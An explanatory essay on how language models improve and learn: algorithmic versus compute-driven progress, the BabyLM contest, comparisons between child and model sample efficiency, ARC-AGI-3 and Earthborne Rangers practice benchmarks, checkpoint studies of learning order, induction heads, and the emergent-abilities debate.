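A lower loss can come from more computing power or from using it better. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024. They collected more than 200 results on standard texts from 2012 to 2023 and fitted scaling laws in which the effective amount of compute and data could grow with time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval from five to 14 months, which is a gain in efficiency of about 2.8 times a year. Even so, they attributed roughly 60% to 95% of the improvement in recent models to the growth of compute itself, depending on the models compared.

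Their model assumed that an efficiency gain is the same multiplier at every scale, so an improvement that halves the compute needed for a small training run also halves it for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed the important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of ten.

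Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They found that the transformer's loss falls along a steeper power law, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an old and a new design perform equally well at 10^15 operations. Beyond that point, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as the 0.05th power of compute for the old design and as the 0.06th power for the new one. If the new design uses C operations, the old one needs (C/10^15)^0.2 times as much compute to match it. That is about six times as much when C is 10^19, and a hundred times as much when C is 10^25. The invention is the same in both cases, so how much more efficient today's algorithms are depends on the size of the model.

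When Gundlach and colleagues took scale into account, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of it from the move from LSTMs to transformers. A laboratory that trained only small models would have seen far slower progress over the same years. The result also suggests that some apparent algorithmic progress is a by-product of spending more, because existing ideas bring larger benefits at bigger budgets.

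Neither study separates the effect of better text from that of better networks. Patel and Han (2026) separate them in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss, because a model has a lower loss on test text that resembles its own training data.

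At 10^19 operations, better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so new recipes helped even without new text. Together, the gains cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year, compared with the 2.8 a year that Ho and colleagues found.

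The text had certainly changed. The 2019 collection consisted of about nine billion tokens from web pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection consisted of pages selected from copies of much of the web by a classifier trained to pick out those that make models better. This may make the result look slightly better than it is, because if "better" was judged by multiple-choice tests, models trained on the selected text will do especially well on such tests.

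The bigger reservation is that Patel and Han's largest runs used about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. They themselves argue that small models gain most from careful data selection, because they have little capacity to waste, and that a very large model can probably take in mediocre text without much harm. Much of the research on networks also made it possible to train huge models at all, by keeping gradients stable and fitting the work into memory, and experiments with small models don't measure that benefit. Although their ratio of about three to one in favour of data is good evidence about small models, it is a weak guide to models the size of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

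In a public contest known as the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors use the same text to train a small language model of about 124 million parameters on eight standard chips. They compete to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text in the shortest time. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025. Since the text is fixed, this fifteenfold gain comes from other changes. Part of it comes from programming the chips better, which speeds up each operation without changing the number of operations.

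The contest is one of the few places where outsiders can see who improved a training method and by how much. In an April 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR reviewed the contest's history and separated people's contributions from those of AI agents. One of the biggest ideas, a new update rule called Muon, came with the third record. Some easy gains remained after the early records, and people were still finding new ideas at the 58th, which introduced a variant of attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another.

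The contest has serious gaps as evidence about AI-assisted research. It records only successful attempts, so nobody can compare how often people and agents fail. An agent's training data may also have included the winning idea, since earlier entries and the papers behind them are public. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, an improvement at 124 million parameters can help much more or much less in a model thousands of times larger.

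Training data may also be the area where AI assistance helps soonest. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training text are the sort that automated researchers could find by training on one selection after another and keeping what works. But the limited supply of text could slow this progress. People can filter a fixed collection only so many times, and Patel and Han did not test how far AI-written text can replace the pages that have run out.

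All these gains are measured in operations saved, which is different from needing fewer examples. If a better dataset cuts the compute for a given score twelvefold, and the saving falls evenly on parameters and tokens, the model reads about 3.5 times less text. It learns from fewer tokens because someone chose better ones, with no change to the network's design or update rule.

Developers often don't try to minimize the number of training examples anyway. Patel and Han note that the leading models train on up to a hundred times as much text as the Chinchilla results recommend for their size. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run than a larger model of the same ability, and companies run their models an enormous number of times, both for customers and during reinforcement learning. The trillions of tokens that a model is trained on therefore reflect what its developers found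 economical, and are only an upper limit on how much text was needed to reach the same ability.

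## Comparisons with human learners

Neural networks have low sample efficiency during training, meaning that they need a lot of experience to learn something. After training, however, the best language models of 2026 can learn some new tasks from less experience than people need.

### Words heard and words read

A 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues analyzed day-long recordings from American homes and found that young children heard about 12,000 words a day from nearby adults. At that rate, a child hears about 57 million words by the age of 13. Adults in some homes talk much more, and older children also read, so 100 million words is a generous round figure for an ordinary childhood.

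Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. An English token is about three quarters of a word on average, so that is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 childhoods at 100 million words each. OLMo 3, whose developers publish its data and checkpoints, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 44,000 childhoods.

These ratios compare the total amount of language each learner receives, but the two don't learn the same things. No child learns tax law, Python and forty languages, as a model can, and developers keep training a model long after it has learned the basics. A fairer comparison would measure how much language each learner needed to acquire the same skill.

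In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the language-model data for that comparison. They gave the start of a sentence, such as "I love", to checkpoints of OLMo 3 and of Pythia, an older family of open models. They then compared the probabilities of a correct ending ("books") and an incorrect one ("book"). In the Pythia models, the preference for correct forms began to grow by about 100 million tokens of training and levelled off between one and ten billion. By then the correct form was 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect one.

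The study tested no people, but English-speaking children usually start adding the plural "s" before they are three, when they have heard perhaps 13 million words. Pythia had been trained on about 75 million words by the time its preference was rising quickly. The children were producing plurals in speech, while the models were only rating endings, which looks like the easier task.

Part of that gap comes from how developers train models. Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. The training program had therefore adjusted the parameters fewer than 50 times after the first 100 million tokens. Large batches keep many chips busy at once, but they are a poor way to find out how little text a network needs. With smaller batches, Pythia might have learned plurals from much less text.

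To study meaning, Shirin Abkenar and her colleagues measured when the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model came close to its final values. In Pythia, this convergence began well after a billion tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion. But those numbers could keep changing long after a model starts using the word sensibly, so this result is weaker evidence about understanding than the other result is about grammar.

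### Models raised on 100 million words

Limiting the text a network is trained on is a better way to find out how much language it needs. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest held every year since 2023, does this. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants to its two main tracks train a model on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words, and the organisers test it mostly on grammar. One widely used test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

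The results are better than one would expect from the 110,000-fold ratio. Alex Warstadt and his fellow organisers reported in 2023 that the winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Much of English grammar can evidently be learned from a childhood's worth of text, and most of the text used to train the big models must contribute to something else.

The word limits understate how much text a model can process in training, though. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like. A model in the larger track can therefore read 100 million words ten times, for a total of a billion. The organisers of the 2024 contest found that entries trained with more computing power tended to score higher, so some of the models' success comes from doing more computation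 on the same text.

The 2025 winner for language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in words that the training program has hidden. Hiding different words on each pass turns one sentence into several exercises, and this model also adjusted the choice of hidden words as training went on. The organisers ranked entries separately on how closely they resembled people, because a model can get the right answers even if the sentences that are hard for it are not the ones that are hard for people. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced an additional track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the fourth contest, held in 2026. English has few word endings and a rigid word order, so English alone was a narrow basis for conclusions about language in general.

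A model that scores well on BLiMP is still far from matching a three-year-old's command of language. Children have to find the words in a stream of sound, whereas the models get text with the spaces already in place. Only 39% of the text in the first BabyLM collections was the kind of language a child plausibly meets, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest was other good-quality text. A child who has heard 10 million words can also ask for a biscuit, refuse a bath and follow a story about someone who isn't there, and the BabyLM contest measures little of this.

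The way adults talk to small children doesn't seem to be especially helpful for learning language, at least for networks. *BabyBabelLM* cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on such speech did not consistently improve a model's grammar.

### Millions of games in three days

The same contrast appears in games, which are easier to count than words. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of Go. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about 19 a second, and then won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

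A Go professional who plays ten games a day for thirty years plays about 110,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 45 times as many, which would take more than 1,300 years at ten a day. It learned in less time than any person ever has, but it needed far more games to do so.

The count is a little unfair to AlphaGo Zero in two ways. First, the program overtook the older version after 36 hours, so about half the games would have been enough. Second, human professionals study centuries of other people's openings and recorded games, while AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and had to rediscover that knowledge alone. Neither point is enough to explain a 45-fold gap, especially since few players need 110,000 games to turn professional.

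### Does evolution count as training?

People who think these comparisons unfairly favor children often point to evolution. They argue that hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a baby's brain, while a network starts from random numbers. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so a few trillion words might not seem excessive.

Evolution has to pass on its results through the genome, which is small. The genome has about three billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it holds less than 0.8 gigabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution therefore can't have handed down anything like a trained network. Nor did it hand down particular languages, since a baby born to French speakers and brought up in Japan learns Japanese.

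A small amount of inherited information can still replace a lot of data. A foal walks within hours of birth, so genomes can store some skills nearly complete. They can also store a good way of learning. The code that defines a transformer is tiny compared with its trained parameters, yet switching from older networks to transformers saved enormous amounts of computation. If evolution produced a much better learning procedure than gradient descent on next-word prediction, along with some useful expectations about objects and people, that would explain much of why children need so few examples.

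Children are still sample-efficient, even if evolution helps explain why. Whether to count evolution as part of their experience depends on the question. It doesn't matter for estimating how many examples a learner will need tomorrow, but it should be included in the total experience needed to produce a speaker of English. A comparable total for a model should include the work of the people who designed it and the experience of the billions of people whose lives went into its training text. I doubt anyone can calculate those totals.

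### What children see and do

A word count leaves out what children see, touch and do. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, often estimates the visual part. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in some 115 trillion bytes, nearly twice the roughly 60 trillion bytes of text in Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens.

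The raw volume of visual data overstates how much information it contains, because one moment of vision is almost identical to the next. Blind children miss nearly all of that visual data and still learn to talk, so sight can't be what makes up for a shortfall of trillions of words. Pictures haven't helped the networks much either. The 2024 BabyLM contest had a track for models that learned from both images and text, and no entry beat the organisers' own baseline models. That may only be because nobody has yet found the right way to combine the two.

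Acting probably matters more than seeing, since a learner who can choose what to try next may need far fewer tries. Suppose a dial runs from 1 to 1,000 and a bell rings at every setting above some unknown point. A learner who tests the middle of the remaining range each time finds the point in ten tries. A learner who only watches settings picked at random must wait until the two settings on either side of that point have both come up, which takes about 1,500 observations on average. A language model in pretraining is like the second learner, because it gets whatever text comes next and can't choose what to try.

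### Unfamiliar puzzles

In-context learning changes the comparison with human learners, because a trained model can try things, see what happens and adjust within a single session. On this view, pretraining is the slow process that builds a fast learner, and we should compare that fast learner with a person facing something new.

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, come closest to that comparison. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later reached 91.25%. One entry with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public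 leaderboard, so a solver can make some progress on these puzzles without training on internet text.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many moves the player uses, so it directly measures learning per unit of experience. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

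To set a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's number of moves, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the baseline depend partly on luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution. A model that beats the current baseline has therefore beaten a typical successful player, but not necessarily a very good one.

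ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than models even after models could finish the games.

The result depends on what information the model keeps between moves. Under the standard conditions, it keeps only the notes it writes. The comparison with people used the other conditions, under which the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the record when it gets too long.

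| Model | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The first row comes from ARC Prize and the others from Faisal. Letting a model keep its reasoning seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their train of thought after every move. Doing so had already made a large difference to an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

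People are still much cheaper. The foundation paid its participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's $18,817 would have paid for more than a thousand games at those rates. Most of a participant's fee pays for time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy the brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on only one graphics card. The system tries a few moves at a time and records the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Its parameters are not trained on the test games.

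On these games, the best models now learn from less experience than most people, if we count only from the first move. Both people and models start with a great deal of prior knowledge, and the models have trained on trillions of words. Developers can also practise on the 25 games that ARC Prize has made public, whereas the human players were ordinary people who came in for a session. Unlike learning to run a kitchen, each game has a definite goal, and the same move always has the same effect.

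### When the session ends

A person who spends an afternoon learning a new game is usually better at it the next morning. A model's parameters do not change as it plays, so by the next session it has lost everything it worked out unless someone saved it. A milder version of this problem occurs within a long session, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Notes help, but they contain only what the model wrote down, and much skill is hard to put into words.

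Epoch AI uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game that takes an experienced player two to four hours, to test whether models improve with practice. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can keep notes throughout, but only the last two attempts count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed flat even over 30 attempts, far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. The models hardly experimented. Players build a deck of cards before each attempt, and each model used one type of deck for at least half of its practice games.

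That changed within months. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one version of the test with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts.

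The human figures come from 13 people whom the benchmark's creators found through their own contacts, so "almost as much as humans" is a rough comparison. Epoch also had to measure the gains differently for people and models. It can run a model afresh with only two attempts and tell it to do its best from the start, but it can't make a person forget the game, so it compared people's last attempts with their first. People knew that their first attempts didn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger, though Epoch didn't see anyone waste those attempts.

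Astra's first results on the game were so good that Epoch banned one card from later tests. The model had found that the card let it avoid much of the planning the game normally demands, and the best human player had found the same trick.

### One learner, many copies

Each person has to learn everything separately, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. If 110,000 copies of Llama 3 are running, its training text divided among them comes to about as many words per copy as a child hears growing up. With a million copies, it comes to 11 million words each, which a child hears in about two and a half years. For a company deciding whether training is worth the money, the amount of text per copy is what matters, which is a good reason for developers not to worry much about sample efficiency.

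Copying a trained system doesn't make the original learn any faster. A skill for which only a few hundred examples exist, such as treating a very rare disease, is just as hard to learn however many copies there are. The copies also share the same gaps in what they have learned, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Copies of a model could learn more if they pooled what they found. A million copies, each working on a different job, would meet more cases in a day than any person meets in a career. At present, most of that experience is lost when a session ends. To keep it, a developer has to train on records of the sessions or pass notes from one copy to another, as people do when they write a manual.

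## Observing models while they train

To find out what a model learned first, researchers need copies of it saved at many points during training, called checkpoints. The leading companies keep theirs private, so most of this work uses two open projects. EleutherAI, a research group, trained its Pythia models on the same text in the same order and released 154 checkpoints of each. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its newer and larger OLMo models. Both projects also publish the training text, so researchers can count how many times a particular name had appeared in a model's training by a given step.

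An experimenter loads a checkpoint, asks it a fixed set of questions, records the answers, and repeats this with the next checkpoint. Step 1,000 of Pythia's training comes after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through.

### Familiar names first

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is the larger country. Brazil is about 15 times larger, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo-2's training text. A model that picks the more familiar name will answer France, and one that always picks the first name will answer whichever country the question names first. Only a model that has learned something about the countries' areas will answer Brazil in either order.

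They tested 26 checkpoints of each OLMo-2 model on nine such comparisons, about countries, American states, universities, films and people. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choices from how often each name had appeared in training so far, the order of the names, and the true values. They left out one of these three factors at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

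The models relied first on frequency, then on position, and only later, if at all, on the true values. For country areas, the models with one billion and seven billion parameters never progressed beyond position. The 13-billion model started to follow the true areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion.

An ordinary score could easily have hidden the first phase. Large countries tend to appear more often in text, so a model with no information about area can beat chance by choosing famous names. But Chan and colleagues also asked which item was smaller. At the 32-billion model's first public checkpoint, frequency best predicted its answers in eight of those nine tasks, although the famous name is usually wrong there. The early answers therefore reflected familiarity rather than a rough grasp of size.

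To find out what causes the phases, the researchers trained small models of 163 million parameters on text they could alter. These models did not learn to compare countries' areas from natural text alone, so some runs included sentences that stated the right answer. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the text, the model stayed in the position phase. At 0.1%, it began to answer according to the true areas around step 2,500. At 1%, it did so within the first 1,000 steps and skipped the position phase. Making all countries about equally common in the text weakened the frequency phase and helped the model answer correctly sooner.

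This is good evidence that the text itself determines which phases occur in the small models, but for the large models Chan and colleagues have shown only that the phases come in the same order. They call the last phase the "correct algorithm", which goes slightly beyond what they measured. A model's answers could follow the true areas because it compares two stored quantities, or because it roughly associates Brazil with being large.

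### Does every model learn in the same order?

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four open families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks. In 53 of the tasks, the model performs one operation, such as putting a word in uppercase or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain operations, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING".

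The models first learned copying and simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned changes of case, followed by word endings, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder combinations. Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by when each model first reached 80% accuracy. The average correlation between rankings was 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The lowest was 0.64, although the model families had trained on different text.

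That agreement depends on the 80% mark. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the correlations fell substantially. They suspect that a weak model can reach that fraction without being able to do the task. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the shared order is the order in which models become competent, and it may not hold for the whole course of learning.

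Combined tasks came after their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combination came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word. Either the model can do the combination without the part, or the test of the part is harder than it looks.

Developers can also change the order of the training text. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same samples in four orders: random, sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, sorted by word frequency, and sorted by variety of verbs. They took 14 measurements of the parameters at each checkpoint and used a statistical method to divide the training into stages. All four orders produced the same sequence of stages, but the models spent different amounts of time in each stage.

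The result is weaker than it sounds because Elgaar and Amiri fixed the number of stages at five in advance, fitted one set of stages to all the runs together, and used only models with 14 million parameters for this part. The stages also describe the models' parameters, not their abilities, and some abilities did depend on the order of the training data. Sorting by word frequency lowered the models' scores by about 14 percentage points, on average, on a grammar test about phrases such as "at least" and "at most".

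Training on something else first can change the timing considerably. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before any English. On 17 tasks from Liu and colleagues' list, it reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the same network without the logic. That saving is much larger than the number of logic tokens, so the method improved sample efficiency, at least for a model of that size and on those tasks.

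### Single words before combinations

Testing a model's answers can miss information that the model represents internally but does not yet use. Researchers therefore also use probes, which are small classifiers, each trained to predict one piece of information from the network's internal activity. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of the smallest OLMo-2 model, saved every 1,000 steps early in its training.

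Some probes had to separate sentences that differ in one decisive word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Others had to combine several words. Lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him involve the same act, and neither "protect" nor "humiliate" is enough to classify the sentence without the other words.

| What the probe had to detect | Step at which it reached 70% | Accuracy from word counts alone |
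|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 1,000 | 86% |
| A positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 80% |
| A moral difference that depends on several words | 5,000 | 63% |
| A grammatical error | 6,000 | 59% |

Reblitz-Richardson describes the first two as arriving abruptly and the other two as building up over 3,000 to 5,000 steps. "Abruptly" here means quickly on a scale of 1,000 steps. The probe for loaded words was right about 59% of the time before training, about 75% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, so even that change was still under way at step 1,000.

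The order might only reflect the difficulty of the test sentences. As the last column shows, a classifier that only counts words, with no language model, does progressively worse on the four tasks in the same order. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the dates alone therefore can't distinguish a stage in the model's development from the difficulty of the sentences.

A better test was to train the moral probe on three kinds of sentence and try it on a fourth that shared almost none of the words that indicate the right answer. Accuracy rose from 55% at the start of training to about 82% by step 9,000, compared with only about 60% using word counts. The model had evidently learned to represent something about how the words combine.

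### Induction heads

In one well-studied case, researchers know which parts of the network produce a sudden change. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, these heads make B more likely as the next token.

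Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict that if token B followed token A earlier in the text, it will follow A again. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so B carries the information that it came after A. When the model reaches the second A, the other head, called the induction head, attends to B because it came after an A, and raises B's probability. This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training, so the heads can't be relying on a stored table of common phrases.

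Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Perplexity, the effective number of options the model is choosing between, had been at most 14% lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, and was now about a third lower. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

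It makes sense for the two to coincide. Long texts repeat names, phrases and formats, so a model that can look up what followed last time has more to use with every extra page. On the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions. They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake the copying rule would produce because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

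Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could appear at the same time because of some other cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the models to test the link. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, which need two layers, and never show the jump. When the design was changed so that a single head could see both a token and the one before it, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar jump in a small network trained on a labelling task. The network first guessed between the two labels in its prompt, then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

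Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model and no removal experiments on those models, and they called that evidence correlational. A later study supported their caution. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from 12 models with up to seven billion parameters, then gave each model ten worked examples and a new case. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance little more than removing heads at random.

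Another kind, function-vector heads, mattered there instead. Their output carries a compact description of the task. When researchers add that output to a prompt without useful examples, the model usually still does the task. In Pythia, induction heads appear around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suspect that the simpler mechanism helps the model find the more complex one.

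The two studies also measured in-context learning differently. Removing induction heads does affect the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in all but the smallest models. Accuracy with worked examples starts to rise when induction heads appear and keeps rising gradually throughout training. In-context learning can therefore look sudden or gradual depending on the measure.

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) used two numbers to describe how a network represents a document: how easily the document's tokens can be told apart from those of other documents, and how many independent directions they vary in. Eight trained models all ended in one small region of the map formed by these numbers, while most untrained ones drifted away from it. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, almost none of the deep-layer measurements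 were inside the region at training step 256, but the vast majority were by step 512. Song and colleagues interpret this change as a phase transition, like water freezing.

They had no checkpoint between those two steps, so their graph can't show whether the change was sudden or spread evenly over the 256 steps. "Transition" is therefore a safer word than "sudden". The untrained network at step 0 also falls inside the region, so Song and colleagues need a further measurement, of how each layer's change carries over to the next, to distinguish it from a trained one. The transition comes before Pythia's induction heads form.

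### The dispute over emergent abilities

Sudden gains also appear when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, the largest GPT-3 model got a perfect score on two-digit addition, while a version with 13 billion parameters got about half right and smaller versions far fewer. If abilities appear this way, researchers can't predict them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

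Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy per token | Exact answer, 5 tokens | Exact answer, 20 tokens |
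|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

The first column rises in equal steps, but the last makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. A test of 100 questions exaggerates this effect, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will probably score zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for partly correct sums, the jumps in arithmetic largely turned into smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

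The argument explains the shape of many curves, but the jumps still matter because the exact score is often the important one in practice. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs to call it. The smooth measure also helps forecasters only if they know beforehand which measure to use and how it will grow.

Later work supports parts of both positions. In 2023 Hu and colleagues sampled enough answers from small models to catch rare successes, and showed that the models improve even on tasks where they seem to score zero. This let them forecast a larger model's programming score accurately. But in 2024 Du and colleagues found that on several tests, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the answers were scored with a smooth measure. The same year, Snell and colleagues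 found that a little extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models, and used the size of that shift to predict when larger models would show it without the extra training.

Wei and colleagues were right that some abilities stay near chance for a long time and then improve quickly, but they were too pessimistic about predicting those improvements. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates many jumps and probably creates some. It can't explain the induction-head bump, because that bump appears in the loss itself.

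### How separate skills can add up to a smooth loss

A model's overall loss follows a smooth power law as developers add parameters and text, even if the model learns some things in jumps. To explain this, Michaud and colleagues suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks.

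Rank the skills by how much of the text calls for them, and let that share fall as a power law, so that skill number k matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Lacking a skill adds a fixed amount to the loss on those tokens. Training favours whatever lowers the loss most, so the model learns the common skills first. After it has learned n of them, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total share of all the later ones:

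1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ 1/(α n^α)

This is a power law in n, although every skill arrived in a jump.

With α = 1, the most common skill covers 61% of the text, the second 15% and the third 7%. Once a model has learned the ten most common skills, 5.8% of the text still requires a skill it lacks. That share falls to 0.6% after 100 skills and about 0.06% after 1,000. Skill number 500 covers about one token in 400,000. A model could learn it overnight without a visible change in the loss curve, while a test of that skill would go from failure to success.

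To derive scaling laws from skills, Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameters. The avoidable loss then falls with exponent α as the network grows. For text, they assume that every skill takes the same number of examples to learn. With α = 1, a skill ten times further down the list is 100 times rarer, so learning ten times as many skills takes 100 times as much text. In general, the exponent for text is α/(1 + α), which is smaller than the exponent for parameters.

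The Chinchilla results allow a rough check of the theory. DeepMind's fit gave an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, from which the theory predicts 0.25 for text, and the measured value was 0.28. Epoch AI's later fit to the same experiments gave 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for text, where the theory predicts 0.26. The theory therefore roughly agrees with DeepMind's fit but not with Epoch AI's, which is probably better.

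Chan and colleagues' experiments support the idea that a skill's frequency in the training text determines when a model learns it, since the small models learned to compare countries sooner when more of their text demonstrated how. The results fit less well with the idea that a model acquires a fixed list of skills and keeps them, because picking the more familiar name was useful for a while before better strategies replaced it. Liu and colleagues add that the method Michaud's team used to find skills in real models often groups tokens that share no recognisable skill, and that the theory treats skills as independent when many seem to build on others.

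The theory is a simplification, but it explains why a company can forecast its next model's loss closely and still be surprised by what the model can do. The formula gives the number of skills a model has at each loss, but nobody knows which skills those are.

### What checkpoints can miss

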